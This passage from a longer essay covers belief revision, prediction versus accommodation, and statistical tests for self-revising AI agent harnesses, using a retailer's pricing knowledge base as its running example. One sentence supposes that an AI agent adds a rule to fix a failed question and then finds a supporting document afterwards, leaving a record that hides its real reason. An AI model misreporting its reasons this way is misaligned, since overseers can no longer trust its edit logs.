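The most disputed principle of AGM is Recovery, which holds that removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a historical novel and stops believing that she had a child. They later learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery would then restore the belief that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for it was the novel.

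This happens because the contraction removes too little. For Recovery to hold, the reader must keep believing that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son, a belief that also came only from the novel. The discovery about the book discredited a source, but AGM only adds or removes sentences and doesn't represent where they came from. It can rank beliefs by how readily someone would give them up, but the ranking has to come from outside the theory.

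A belief base is closer to an actual knowledge base. It lists only the beliefs that someone holds independently, and the rest follow from those. If the base contains the claims that Cleopatra had a son and that she had a daughter, giving up the claim that she had a child removes both, and adding that claim back doesn't restore them.

Two belief bases can also contain the same information but change differently when new information arrives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy, and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, and Bob now expects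 her not to.

But a base doesn't record why Abe expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy. If he got the idea from a newspaper that later printed a correction, nothing in his base connects the correction to the belief. Pollock and Gillies argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that no theory can succeed if it covers only beliefs and the logical relations between them. They say it must also include the arguments that support those beliefs and allow for new information that defeats an argument.

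### Withdrawing a rule with its reasons

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, stores such reasons in a form that a program can use. Every entry has one or more justifications. An entry is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. A justification can require some entries to be in and others to be out.

The retailer's pricing rules could look like this:

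| Entry | Justification |
|---|---|
| A. The wholesale list gives prices without tax | The list itself |
| B. The website uses the wholesale list | Assumed unless F is in |
| C. Website prices exclude tax | A and B |
| D. Customers pay exactly the website price | Past invoices |
| E. Every order gets a one-sixth discount | C and D |
| F. The website has its own price list | None yet |
| G. Business customers can get a tax invoice | C, or the company's terms |

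If website prices excluded 20% tax and customers still paid exactly the website price, the company would have to be giving a one-sixth discount. The editor reasoned correctly, but from a false rule about tax.

Now the finance department confirms that the website has its own price list, so F comes in. B goes out, because the editor assumed it only in the absence of F. C depends on B, so it goes out too, and E follows because it depends on C. G stays in because the company's terms also support it. The system withdraws both false rules in a single update, and the program's answers to questions about totals stay correct throughout. (The editor still has to add the true rule that website prices include tax.)

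Doyle's system doesn't delete entries that are out, so if the company later adopts the wholesale list for its website and F goes out again, C comes back without anyone having to write it again. Support also can't be circular. If a help page takes a rule from the knowledge base, and the knowledge base cites the help page as its source, the two can't keep each other in.

This depends on what the editor recorded. If the editor had recorded "raised the score by 40 questions" as the reason for the discount rule, the rule would have stayed in when the tax rule went out, and customers would have been quoted prices one-sixth too low. The score explains why the editor kept the discount rule, but it doesn't show that the rule depends on the tax rule.

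### Forgotten reasons

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people don't keep records like this and couldn't if they tried. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia probably can't remember where they learned it. If people had to drop every belief they could no longer give a reason for, they would lose most of what they know. Harman thought people should drop a belief when they come to think their reasons for it were bad, but not merely because they have forgotten those reasons.

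In one of Harman's examples, Karen receives a report that she has little aptitude for history. Because she had earned a good grade in a history course, she concludes that the course must have been easy. Days later, she learns that the report contained someone else's results. She stops trusting the report, but may not remember that her opinion of the course came from it. Harman thinks she can reasonably go on believing that the course was easy.

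That verdict is hard to accept, since nothing supports her opinion any more. It is more plausible as a claim about what we can expect of people with limited memories. The retailer can record the source of each of its 300 rules for almost nothing, so Harman's argument gives it little reason not to.

His argument matters more for the rules whose sources have already disappeared. Deleting them all would remove correct ones, such as the rule based on a courier's unwritten habit of refusing large parcels. The editor could instead keep them in force, mark them as untraced and check them first when a correction lowers the score. Suppose the discount rule were one of 12 untraced rules among the 300. When the tax correction lowered the score, the editor could retest it, removing one of the 12 each time. This would find the discount rule in at most 12 tests, rather than the thousands needed to check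 every pair.

### Three recent systems

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe *PACMI* as a truth maintenance system for an AI agent's memories, which are in ordinary language. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, PACMI marks the old address as superseded. It then follows the links from that memory to others that depended on it, such as restaurant suggestions, and marks these as needing a check or as useful only for questions about the past, without deleting any memories.

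On 300 test questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best of the earlier methods made 29. Most of the advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without this step, PACMI's accuracy fell from 99% to 83%. Without the step that follows links from one memory to the next, it made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, so the model usually received the new fact alongside the old ones even without the links. The links may matter more in a large knowledge base.

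The same experiment provides good evidence against overwriting. A method that rewrote memories in place answered 42% of the questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. However, people had supplied the links between memories in advance. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a program could find these links in ordinary text, as the retailer would need it to do for existing rules.

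Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, borrow a practice from software development, where programmers propose a change for others to review before it becomes part of the code. Their system breaks new sources into factual claims and compares each with the existing document. It drops claims the document already covers, assigns new ones to sections, and flags any that contradict the text. The reviewer gets a list of proposed claims as well as the changes in wording, so they can reject a false claim without searching for it in a rewritten paragraph.

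They used the system to add information from other languages to English Wikipedia articles. Language models then used the revised articles to answer questions about this information. Their average accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 29.5% for the original articles and 48.4% when a model had rewritten the articles directly from the sources. On questions about what the English articles already contained, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.7%, and the other rewriting methods caused similar losses.

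These figures measure whether an article includes its sources' claims, not whether those claims are true. The system left out new claims that contradicted the article, because the experiments had no human reviewer and Martin and Van Durme consider deciding which source to trust an unsolved problem. Under this policy, the retailer's false tax rule would remain until a person reviewed the conflict. That is still better than rejecting the correction because of the score, since the finance department's objection stays visible.

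*Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the other kind of support, the results. Its agent predicts share prices from charts and writes rules based on its mistakes. Each rule has a log of when it helped or hurt, and under what conditions. The system can add to the log but never changes or deletes earlier entries. It retires a rule that keeps failing but keeps the log, so that the agent can avoid proposing the rule again. Cui and colleagues criticise earlier systems that rewrite or merge rules, because the old results then no longer belong to any existing rule.

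The agent learned from the prices of five large American technology companies from 2013 to 2016, and the researchers tested it on 2017. It predicted the direction of the price correctly 51.2% of the time with no rules, 46.3% with every rule it had written, and 56.5% with the managed rules. When it rewrote rules in place, it was correct 51.1% of the time. In this test, then, the agent did worse with all its rules than with none. But the managed system also had a method for choosing between conflicting rules, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that method from the effect of the logs. The study also covers only one test year, in a mostly rising market, and doesn't compare the agent with a forecaster that always predicts a rise.

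A log of this kind would not have protected the retailer from the discount rule, because the rule helped on every question about totals and would have had an excellent record. The editor would have needed the link from the discount rule to the tax rule, which is the kind of link PACMI uses.

### A complete record of a bad source

The false tax rule could have had a complete record of its source, including the wholesale list's date and page number, the editor's name and the exact original wording. An auditor could use that record to confirm that the editor had copied the information correctly. But the mistake was applying a wholesale list to website prices, and finding it takes someone who knows how the company sets those prices.

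Records can also give a false impression of independence. Two suppliers may both list a table as solid oak because they copied the same manufacturer's description without citing it. The retailer's record would correctly show two sources, but both repeat a single claim. Similarly, an AI agent that adds a rule to fix a failed question can look for a supporting document afterwards, leaving a record that omits the real reason for the edit. Even if every edit has a sound reason, the sequence as a whole may not be justified.

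Provenance records are most useful after someone has found a mistake by other means. Once the finance department explains that the wholesale list doesn't apply to the website, the editor can search the records for every other rule that came from the list. Without those records, the editor would have to recheck all 300 rules or wait for customers to complain.

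## Whether results that shaped a revision can also support it

Suppose the retailer's log shows that the editor wrote the mattress rule after reading failed question 117. The editor then cites the new version's correct answer to that question as evidence that the revision worked. The editor has used one result both to write the rule and to support it. Many scientists and philosophers think the second use is illegitimate.

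Philosophers call it accommodation when someone builds or changes a theory to fit known results, and prediction when a theory fits results that played no part in building it. They have long disagreed about whether prediction supports a theory more strongly than accommodation does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the 19th century that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress the ignorant but should carry no special weight with scientists.

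The strictest view is that a result never supports a theory that someone built to fit it. Ronald Giere defended this view in 1984, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A result supports a claim only if the claim risked failing it.
2. A claim built to fit a result ran no such risk.
3. So the result doesn't support the claim.

### Sixty exceptions or one correction

Suppose a version of the knowledge base gets 140 of the 200 questions right. Two editors, Nora and Paul, each receive the 60 failures with their reference answers. Nora writes one exception for each failure, and her version scores 100%. Paul notices that most of the failures concern delivery dates, and that the program counts calendar days but the reference answers are based on working days. He adds one rule about working days. It fixes 55 of the failures and causes no new ones, so his version scores 97.5%.

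Nora would have scored 100% whatever the 60 reference answers were, because she would have written an exception for each one. Paul's method did not guarantee a high score. Suppose a false rule has an even chance of giving the reference answer to each failed question. This assumption favors the false rule, since most questions about dates have more than two possible answers. Such a rule would still repair 55 or more of the 60 only about once in 190 billion tries. Even if Paul had been ready to try a million rules, the chance that any false one would do so well is only about 1 in 190,000.

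This calculation treats the 60 questions as separate pieces of evidence. If 55 of them were rewordings of one question about deliveries to Leeds, those 55 would provide little more evidence than one question. The calculation also accounts only for luck, so it can't rule out a mistake that all the reference answers share.

If Nora's exceptions carry over to new questions as poorly as the 40 exceptions in the earlier example, her accuracy on them will be about 76%. Paul's should stay near 97%, perhaps a little lower because he chose the rule for its fit. To allow for that choice, suppose he could have written any of a million versions, all specified without looking at the questions. The chance that at least one version with a true accuracy below 86% would score 195 or more is under 5%.

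Nora's exceptions may still all be true. If the reference answers are reliable, so are the exceptions copied from them. But her score does not support the separate claim that the knowledge base will answer customers' questions well. Whether a result supports a revision therefore depends on what is being claimed about the revision.

### What ran the risk?

Giere held that a claim built to fit known facts runs no risk, because those facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson replied in 1990 that this confuses a source of data, which has many possible outcomes, with the one outcome it produced. The source could have produced a different result, which might have refuted the hypothesis. Once Nora has written her exceptions, their content is fixed. If the company's real answer to question 117 had been 30 nights instead of 60, the exception she wrote would have been wrong. Her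 method of writing exceptions could not have failed, because she would have written a different exception to fit the 30-night answer.

The argument therefore has to be about methods, but it is still ambiguous. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, separates two meanings of the statement that a method will produce a fit "no matter what". It can mean that the method produces a fit whatever the data are, or that it produces a fit whether or not the resulting claim is true. The fit is worthless only if the method is of the second kind.

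Data used to build a claim can also support it. Deborah Mayo's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates it, is the average exam score of a class. A teacher who adds up the scores and divides by the number of students will always get an average that fits the scores, but it will be wrong only if the teacher makes a mistake. The scores therefore support the average about as strongly as evidence can, even though the teacher used them to calculate it.

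Mayo replaces the ban on double use with a requirement she calls severity. A result is good evidence for a claim if it fits the claim and the method very probably wouldn't have produced such a good fit if the claim were false. Paul's score meets this requirement as evidence about new questions, but Nora's does not. Mayo still holds that a claim must risk failure to gain support, but she doesn't assume that building the claim from a result always removes that risk.

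Critics have objected that Mayo's requirement would rule out ordinary measurement, because someone who weighs an object always reports a weight that fits the reading. She replies that they have confused reporting some weight, which always happens, with reporting a wrong weight, which rarely happens with a good scale.

Calculating how much a search has weakened a test is harder, and Mayo acknowledges that there is often no general way to do it, even in fully statistical settings. The figure for Paul's rule required assumptions about how many rules he might have tried and how often a false one would succeed.

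### Changes made to save a theory

Karl Popper called a conjecture ad hoc if it was introduced to explain a particular difficulty and could not be tested independently. The motive alone does not make a conjecture ad hoc. In the 1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unknown planet to explain why Uranus strayed from its calculated path. Their proposal protected Newton's theory, but it also implied that the planet should be visible in a particular part of the sky, and observers found Neptune there in 1846.

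By the same standard, Nora's exceptions are ad hoc, because each has consequences only for one question and its near copies. Paul's rule has consequences for every delivery that spans a weekend.

Popper gave two reasons for distrusting ad hoc changes. The better one was that science should look for theories that are open to more tests, and ad hoc changes add no tests. The other was that it is circular to explain a fact with a theory and then give that fact as the only reason to believe the theory. This objection is weak because explaining a fact is not the same as giving evidence for it, and the reasoning is circular only if the theory and the fact are each evidence for the other.

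In his account of how research programmes develop, Imre Lakatos also wanted each revised theory to predict some unexpected new fact. Elie Zahar, who worked in the same tradition, distinguished three faults in changes to a theory: a change may have no new testable consequences, it may have new consequences that nobody has confirmed, or it may clash with the theory's guiding ideas. Paul's rule has new testable consequences, but they remain unconfirmed until someone tries the rule on new questions.

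The argument against double use can rely only partly on Popper and Lakatos. They agreed that a theory gains no support from results it was built to fit, but they also didn't think successful predictions made a theory more probable. Their standards therefore help an editor choose which revision to test next, but not judge how confident to be in it now.

Mayo uses two historical cases to separate good repairs from bad ones. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that great cataclysms had struck the ancient world. When a culture that otherwise kept records had no record of these events, he concluded that its people had collective amnesia. With this method, he could explain away any missing record, whether or not anyone had amnesia.

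In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to test Einstein's prediction about the bending of light. One set of plates, from Sobral in Brazil, seemed to contradict his prediction, and the astronomers concluded that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. They came up with this explanation to account for the plates, but their analysis of the same plates also gave evidence for it that an undistorted mirror would not have produced. Historians still argue about how strong that evidence was at the time.

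An editor who dismisses every failed question as "badly worded" follows Velikovsky's method, whereas one who shows that a question's reference answer comes from a withdrawn price list does what Mayo thinks the astronomers did.

### Results that set a number

John Worrall gives a more precise account of what a theory gains from results used to build it. He divides a theory into a core and free parameters, which are numbers the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can shine this light through two slits, measure the bands on a screen and calculate a wavelength of about 589 nanometres. The bands strongly support that figure if light is a wave, but they don't support the claim that light is a wave, because the physicists had to assume it to do the calculation.

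Worrall calls this conditional support. A core gains unconditional support from "use-novel" results, which follow from it without special adjustment or once other data have set its parameters. For example, astronomers had known for centuries before Copernicus that the planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. This still supported his theory, because anyone watching the planets from a moving Earth should see it. Ptolemy's astronomy could fit the same motions only by adding and adjusting extra circles.

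Worrall considers both the date of a discovery and the theorist's intentions irrelevant. A result counts fully as support for a theory if the theory could have been complete without it, even if the theorist looked at it.

Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, give an example in which this works perfectly. Two rival formulas each have three unknown constants:

z = ax + by + c

z = dx + ey² + f

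Three exact measurements set all the constants in both formulas. Both then fit all three measurements, so the fit is no reason to prefer either one. In a fourth measurement, z is 10. The first formula gives 10 and the second gives about 11.1, so this measurement refutes the second.

Nora needed all 60 failures to write 60 exceptions, so none are left to support her version. Paul needed only one or two to suggest that the company counts working days, so more than 50 are left to support his rule, even though he read them all before writing it.

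Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl object that real data are rarely free of error. When measurements contain errors, no fixed number of them determines the constants exactly, and each further measurement improves the estimates. They argue that all the data should be used both to set the constants and to provide support, because reserving some data for each purpose wastes information about both.

### The Bayesian reply

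Bayesians measure support by how much a result changes the odds between two hypotheses:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result under H₁ / probability of the result under H₂)

The formula doesn't include when or why someone thought of a hypothesis. Howson used an example to show that results can support a hypothesis based on them. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back before drawing the next, and 620 are black. They propose that 62% of the tickets in the urn are black, give or take 3 percentage points. The draws strongly support this hypothesis, even though the person used them to form it.

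If the order of discovery doesn't matter, Bayesians have to explain why data often seem to give so little support to a hypothesis devised to fit them. John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1921 that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it. Those reasons strengthen the hypothesis, but people attribute that strength to the successful prediction.

The formula also explains the difference between Nora and Paul. Suppose each of the 60 failed questions had two possible answers. On the theory that the right answers have nothing in common, all 2⁶⁰ possible sets of answers are equally likely. Nora's exceptions amount to one of those sets. They fit the reference answers perfectly, but before anyone saw the answers, that set had only 1 chance in 2⁶⁰ of being right, which cancels out the perfect fit. Steele and Werndl report a similar point by Gerhard Schurz,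 that if a theory can fit every possible set of data equally well, fitting the actual data doesn't make it more probable.

Suppose Paul's rule, if it works at all, gives the right answer to 90% of such questions. The probability of 55 matches and 5 misses in the observed pattern is then 0.9⁵⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 3 in 100 million, which is 35 billion times as high as 1 in 2⁶⁰. Even if a million rules had seemed equally plausible at the start, and together only as likely as the theory that the answers have nothing in common, the odds in favour of Paul's rule over that theory would still be 35,000 to 1. Bayesians account for the size of the search through the starting probability of each rule.

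Counting the same evidence twice is a mistake on any view. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, describe a detective who names a suspect because of an earring and some hair at the scene, and then becomes more confident because the earring and hair fit that suspect. This is no better than counting copies of the Leeds driver's report as new observations. Paul would make the same mistake if the failures convinced him that his rule was right and he then took his score on those questions as further proof.

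To avoid this, he has to estimate how plausible the rule was before he read the failures. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of old evidence. A result that someone already knows has a probability of 1, so it can't raise the probability of anything. Howson's solution is to use the probabilities the person would have assigned if he hadn't known the result. Although the order of discovery makes no difference to the Bayesian formula, these probabilities are hard to reconstruct afterwards, and a rule that has just explained 55 failures is likely to seem more obvious than it did before.

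### Prediction as a sign of good method

Patrick Maher's thought experiment is a strong argument that prediction matters. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another writes down the same list before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both theories are identical and fit the same 99 tosses, but most people would trust only the second person about toss 100, because someone guessing would have a 1 in 2⁹⁹ chance of getting 99 tosses right. The successful predictions are evidence that the second person has a reliable method.

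Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. In this version, the person who watched the tosses seems nearly as trustworthy as the one who predicted them. The original irregular sequence looked like 99 unrelated facts, so fitting them was no evidence about the next toss, but the alternating sequence has a visible pattern. Nora's exceptions resemble the irregular sequence, and Paul's rule resembles the alternating one.

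Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference between prediction and accommodation to overfitting. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method used to fit the data fails to guard against overfitting. When nobody knows how a theory was built from the data, overfitting is a reasonable worry. Correctly predicting data that the theory's author didn't use is indirect evidence that the author avoided it. But prediction adds less once other people can see that the author's method guards against overfitting.

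One such method is Akaike's information criterion, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It estimates how well a formula will predict new data after someone has fitted it to old data. The version that Steele and Werndl explain, for small samples, is

estimated error = −ln(L)/n + p/n + p(p + 1)/(n(n − p − 1))

Here n is the number of measurements, p is the number of fitted constants, and L is the probability (or probability density) of the data under the best-fitting version. The term with L measures how badly the formula fits the old data. It understates how badly the formula will fit new data, because the constants were chosen to fit the old data. The other two terms correct for this on average and grow with the number of constants. Steele and Werndl describe them as a penalty for using the same data twice.

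They compare the formulas z = ax + by + c and z = ax + c on six measurements. The longer formula fits slightly better because it includes the shorter one as a special case. But its penalty is 1.5, compared with about 0.7 for the shorter formula, so its estimated error is higher (5.1 compared with 4.3). Cross-validation gives the same ranking. When they leave out each measurement in turn and predict it from the other five, the average error is 19.0 for the longer formula and 13.8 for the shorter one.

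The penalty works only if p counts every adjustment the results could have prompted. Akaike's criterion wasn't designed for rules that each fit one case, but a rough calculation for Nora shows the problem. The large-sample form of the criterion subtracts one from ln(L) for each constant. If the old version has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, its ln(L) is about −122. Nora's perfect version has an ln(L) of 0, a gain of 122. Subtracting 60 for the exceptions she wrote still leaves her version ahead. But she would have written an exception for any of the 200 questions that had failed, and subtracting 200 puts her version well behind.

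A successful prediction gives some protection against overfitting when nobody can do that count. It is not proof, because a mildly overfitted theory can predict well and noisy data can make a sound theory's prediction fail. Holding data back also leaves fewer cases to base the theory on.

### Tuning climate models

Climate scientists face this question whenever they tune a model. For example, aerosols, small particles from industry and other sources, probably cool the climate overall, but by an uncertain amount, so scientists often choose the value that makes a model best match past temperatures. David Randall and Richard Wood warned in 2007 that if scientists have tuned a model to match an observation, the match can't build confidence in the model.

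Steele and Werndl argue that the same results can both shape a revision and support it. Their example is a 2002 study by Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann, which used temperature records from the past two and a half centuries to compare models that included only human influences on the climate with models that also included natural ones. Harvey and Kaufmann tuned the strength of the aerosol effect and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide in both groups. All the models that fitted best included natural influences.

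The same temperatures therefore both narrowed down the aerosol effect and favoured the models with natural influences over those without. Tuning did not guarantee this result, because the models without natural influences could be adjusted in the same way and still fitted worse.

In Bayesian terms, the support for a group of models depends on an average over all its versions:

P(data | group) = sum over versions of P(data | version) × P(version | group)

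A group of versions can gain support from the data used to tune it because its versions fit better on average, or because the versions that fit were more plausible to begin with. The group doesn't gain much from one version that fits perfectly if most of the others fit badly, or if that version needs an aerosol effect that physicists already considered very unlikely.

Statistical methods differ in how they treat using the same data both to fit a model and to support it. Steele and Werndl discuss a study by Katharine Willett and colleagues, who used humidity records from 1973 to 2003 to estimate the strength of human and natural influences. Both estimates differed clearly from zero, so the team rejected models with only natural influences. Standard significance testing allows this and doesn't penalize the model with both influences for its extra constant. Akaike's criterion would penalize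 it, and cross-validation would test predictions of data left out of the fitting. Steele and Werndl think cross-validation would probably support the same conclusion, because there was a lot of data and only one extra constant, and the models with only natural influences all fitted badly.

They think some doubts about climate models are justified, but not because of double use. Past temperatures may be weak evidence about a future climate unlike any on record, and beating one group of rivals doesn't show that a model is better than alternatives nobody has thought of. Holding out half the past data would solve neither problem. Similarly, if the retailer is about to change its delivery company, even a perfect holdout of last year's questions would reveal little about the new company.

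### HARKing

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced the term HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known") for presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if the researcher had held it beforehand. If a researcher tests 20 independent relationships at the 5% level and none is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. If the paper mentions only that one and calls it a prediction, readers will think the chance of a false positive was 5%.

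*State of the field*, an article on novel prediction, discusses a scientist who secretly fits her theory to data and then announces the same data as a successful prediction. The article suggests that her conduct seems to affect her evidence because she claims more support than she has. That explanation works only if fitting a theory to data supports it less than predicting the data does. Hitchcock and Sober's account offers another explanation, which is that her readers lose a reason to worry about overfitting that they should have kept, even if her theory turns out to be a sensible fit.

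Neither explanation counts against a hypothesis if the researcher openly says that it came after the results. John Hollenbeck and Patrick Wright defended this practice in 2017 under the name THARKing, with a T for "transparently". Unexpected results are often the most informative, and researchers would waste them if they couldn't report what those results suggested. Paul could write in the log that he read all 60 failures, tried four rules and kept the one about working days, so that readers can take the search into account when they judge the rule.

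Listing every comparison doesn't make weak evidence strong. The researcher with 20 comparisons still has a 64% chance of a false positive. The list may also be incomplete, because it leaves out the forking paths, which are the comparisons the researcher would have made if the data had looked different.

### When the whole search is known

Suppose someone had a complete account of how Nora and Paul worked, including what each would have done with other results. The main positions would then judge the two scores as follows:

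| Position | Nora's 60 exceptions | Paul's single rule |
|---|---|---|
| Giere's ban on double use | No support | No support |
| Popper and Lakatos | Almost nothing new to test | Much to test, but not yet more probable |
| Worrall | She needed every failure to write them | Most failures were not needed, so they support it |
| Mayo | The method ensured the fit, true or not | A false rule would almost never fit so well |
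| Howson | The low starting probability cancels the fit | The fit outweighs the low starting probability |
| Hitchcock and Sober | Clear overfitting | Little risk of overfitting |

Nobody in the table thinks Nora's 100% is a good reason to expect 100% on new questions. Everyone except Giere, Popper and Lakatos can accept that the failures that suggested Paul's rule also support it. Giere's ban treats the two editors alike, which is a good reason to reject it.

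Some disagreements would remain even with a complete account. Suppose an editor compares two equally good versions, checks the results after every 40 questions, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. With up to five checks, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. Mayo holds that this makes the evidence weaker than the same results from a fixed-length test. Many Bayesians consider the editor's stopping plan irrelevant, because the probability of these particular answers under each hypothesis is the same either way. They disagree about whether evidence depends on results that could have occurred but didn't.

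Philosophers also disagree about whether prediction adds any support once everything else is known. Howson's formula implies that it doesn't. Roger White argues that even well-informed scientists can't fully judge how reliable their own methods and instruments are, so a successful prediction is still evidence of that reliability.

White's point matters most when the reviser's method is hard to inspect. Paul can list the four rules he tried, but he probably can't list the million he might have tried, and a language model's account of its own search may be no more complete. In that case, testing on new questions is easier than arguing about method. On 50 new questions, Nora's version should get about 38 right and Paul's about 48.

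## Whether a whole history of revisions is justified

Paul's rule about working days is a single revision, and the retailer's knowledge base has been through 40. Someone who wanted to defend version 40 could argue as follows:

1. The first version was justified.
2. The editor had good reason to make each revision at the time.
3. A justified revision of a justified version produces another justified version.
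4. So version 40 is justified.

The third premise is the weak one. A justified revision can still be wrong, and a small risk at each step can become a large one over 40 steps. The steps may also share evidence, so that only two or three of the 40 good reasons are independent. And an early mistake can determine which revisions the editor ever considers. The argument is tempting because careful organisations often review one change at a time. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), for example, asks developers to aim for a harness that changes only when the change is justified.

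### Sixty small risks

Suppose the editor tests 60 useless candidates, each with a 5% chance of acceptance. The expected number of false acceptances is 60 × 0.05 = 3. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The average of three acceptances per loop doesn't require the tests to be independent. If a single chance event decided all 60 tests in a loop, 5% of loops would accept every candidate and 95% would accept none, which still averages three.

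The chance that an edit is good can be well below 95% even after it passes such a test. Suppose the editor also tests five good candidates, each with an 80% chance of acceptance. On average, the loop then accepts four good edits and three useless ones, so about 43% of the accepted edits are useless.

David Makinson, one of the founders of AGM, described a similar problem in 1965, known as the preface paradox. An author has checked and believes every claim in a book, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. If each of the retailer's 300 rules has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 are true is about 5%. A common response is that someone can be justified in believing each of many claims without being justified in believing all of them together. On this view,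 the editor can defend each rule and still expect about three of them to be false.

The paradox fits the finished list of rules better than the process that produced it. A wrong date on page 12 of a book usually doesn't affect page 200, but a false rule added in round 12 of a revision loop stays in every later version the editor tests until someone removes it.

### When justification does carry over

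The argument can be repaired if the editor limits the total risk. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, start from Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. They replace the proof with a statistical test. Suppose that candidate k, if it is no improvement, has at most a probability α(k) of acceptance, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Then

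chance of any false acceptance ≤ α(1) + α(2) + α(3) + …

If the editor keeps this sum at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change in the run is a real improvement, which would make each new version better than all the earlier ones. The tests don't have to be independent, because the proof only adds up the risks.

The condition "whatever happened in earlier rounds" is hard to meet. One way is to freeze the candidate and then test it on newly drawn cases. The quality being measured must also stay the same throughout, and the deployed version must be exactly the one that passed. The retailer doesn't test on new cases because it reuses its 200 questions, and if it changed the judge halfway through, it would no longer be measuring the same quality.

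Even when all this holds, we can conclude only that version 40 is very probably better than version 1. It may still be poor or contain false rules, and a different series of edits might have led to something better.

The guarantee also makes better candidates harder to accept, because the permitted risk has to shrink as the run goes on. One of Wu and colleagues' schedules allows 2.5% for the first test and 0.045% for the tenth. Suppose a candidate wins 55% of the questions on which it differs from the incumbent, and 512 such questions are available. The test they used in their simulations would accept it 29% of the time at the 5% level, but less than 5% of the time at the tenth test's level. No valid test at the tenth test's level could accept it more than 15% of the time with the same data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* similarly concludes that the resources needed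 for verification and evaluation limit how far a reliable loop can improve.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, ran agents that revised their own harnesses for 30 rounds with 200 validation examples. They tested six combinations of benchmark and model, with five runs of each. One form of Wu and colleagues' method accepted no changes, and another accepted three across all the runs.

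Wu and colleagues' own simulations also suggest that the errors a strict limit prevents may not matter much. They ran four sets of simulations. Testing every candidate at the 5% level led to a false acceptance in 3% to 4% of runs, and their method reduced this to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. Their method also accepted fewer useful changes, and its final versions were worse in all four sets.

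### Small losses that the test allows

A loop can make progress with less data if it accepts changes that are at worst slightly harmful. Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, sets a tolerance for losses and limits the expected share of accepted changes whose losses exceed it. In their main experiments, the tolerance was 10 percentage points and the limit was 30%.

If each version is better than the last, the final version is better than the first, but a series of versions that are each not much worse than the last can end much worse than the first. Ten changes that each lose 5 points would all be within TRUST's tolerance, and together they would lose 50. This has the same structure as the puzzle about when someone who loses one hair at a time becomes bald. Wu and colleagues discuss the danger under the name "bio-creep", citing a 2021 study by Jean Feng and colleagues on how regulators could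 approve changes to medical software.

On average, only 2.8% of the changes TRUST accepted failed to bring an improvement. This is evidence about these agents and benchmarks, but TRUST's guarantee alone would allow a much worse history of revisions.

### An error budget for a whole run

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends Wu and colleagues' method to an agent called SEA. SEA's language model stays fixed while the agent revises the harness around it. For each proposed edit, the system runs the old and new harness on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts a correction, because an edit can change the situations the agent gets into and therefore the results used to judge it. The system accepts the edit if the corrected bound is above zero or within a small tolerance below it. Each round produces a certificate recording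 the decision and how much of the run's error budget the test used.

The budget, δ₀, is the total risk allowed for a run of any length. The k-th test receives

δ(k) = δ₀ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1))

The constant 3.39 makes the shares add up to exactly δ₀. With a constant of 2, which Sengupta calls the obvious choice, they would add up to 1.69 times δ₀, so a nominal 5% would actually be about 8.5%. With the constant at 3.39 and δ₀ at 5%, the first test gets 3.1%, the tenth 0.026% and the sixtieth 0.0015%. If SEA used PACE's bets, a candidate would need nine straight wins in the first test, 21 in the tenth and 28 in the sixtieth.

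The budget is meant to limit the chance that a run accepts any harness edit that makes the agent worse by more than the tolerance. It doesn't cover useless edits within the tolerance, good edits that the system rejects, faults already in the harness at the start, or an evaluator that rewards the wrong thing.

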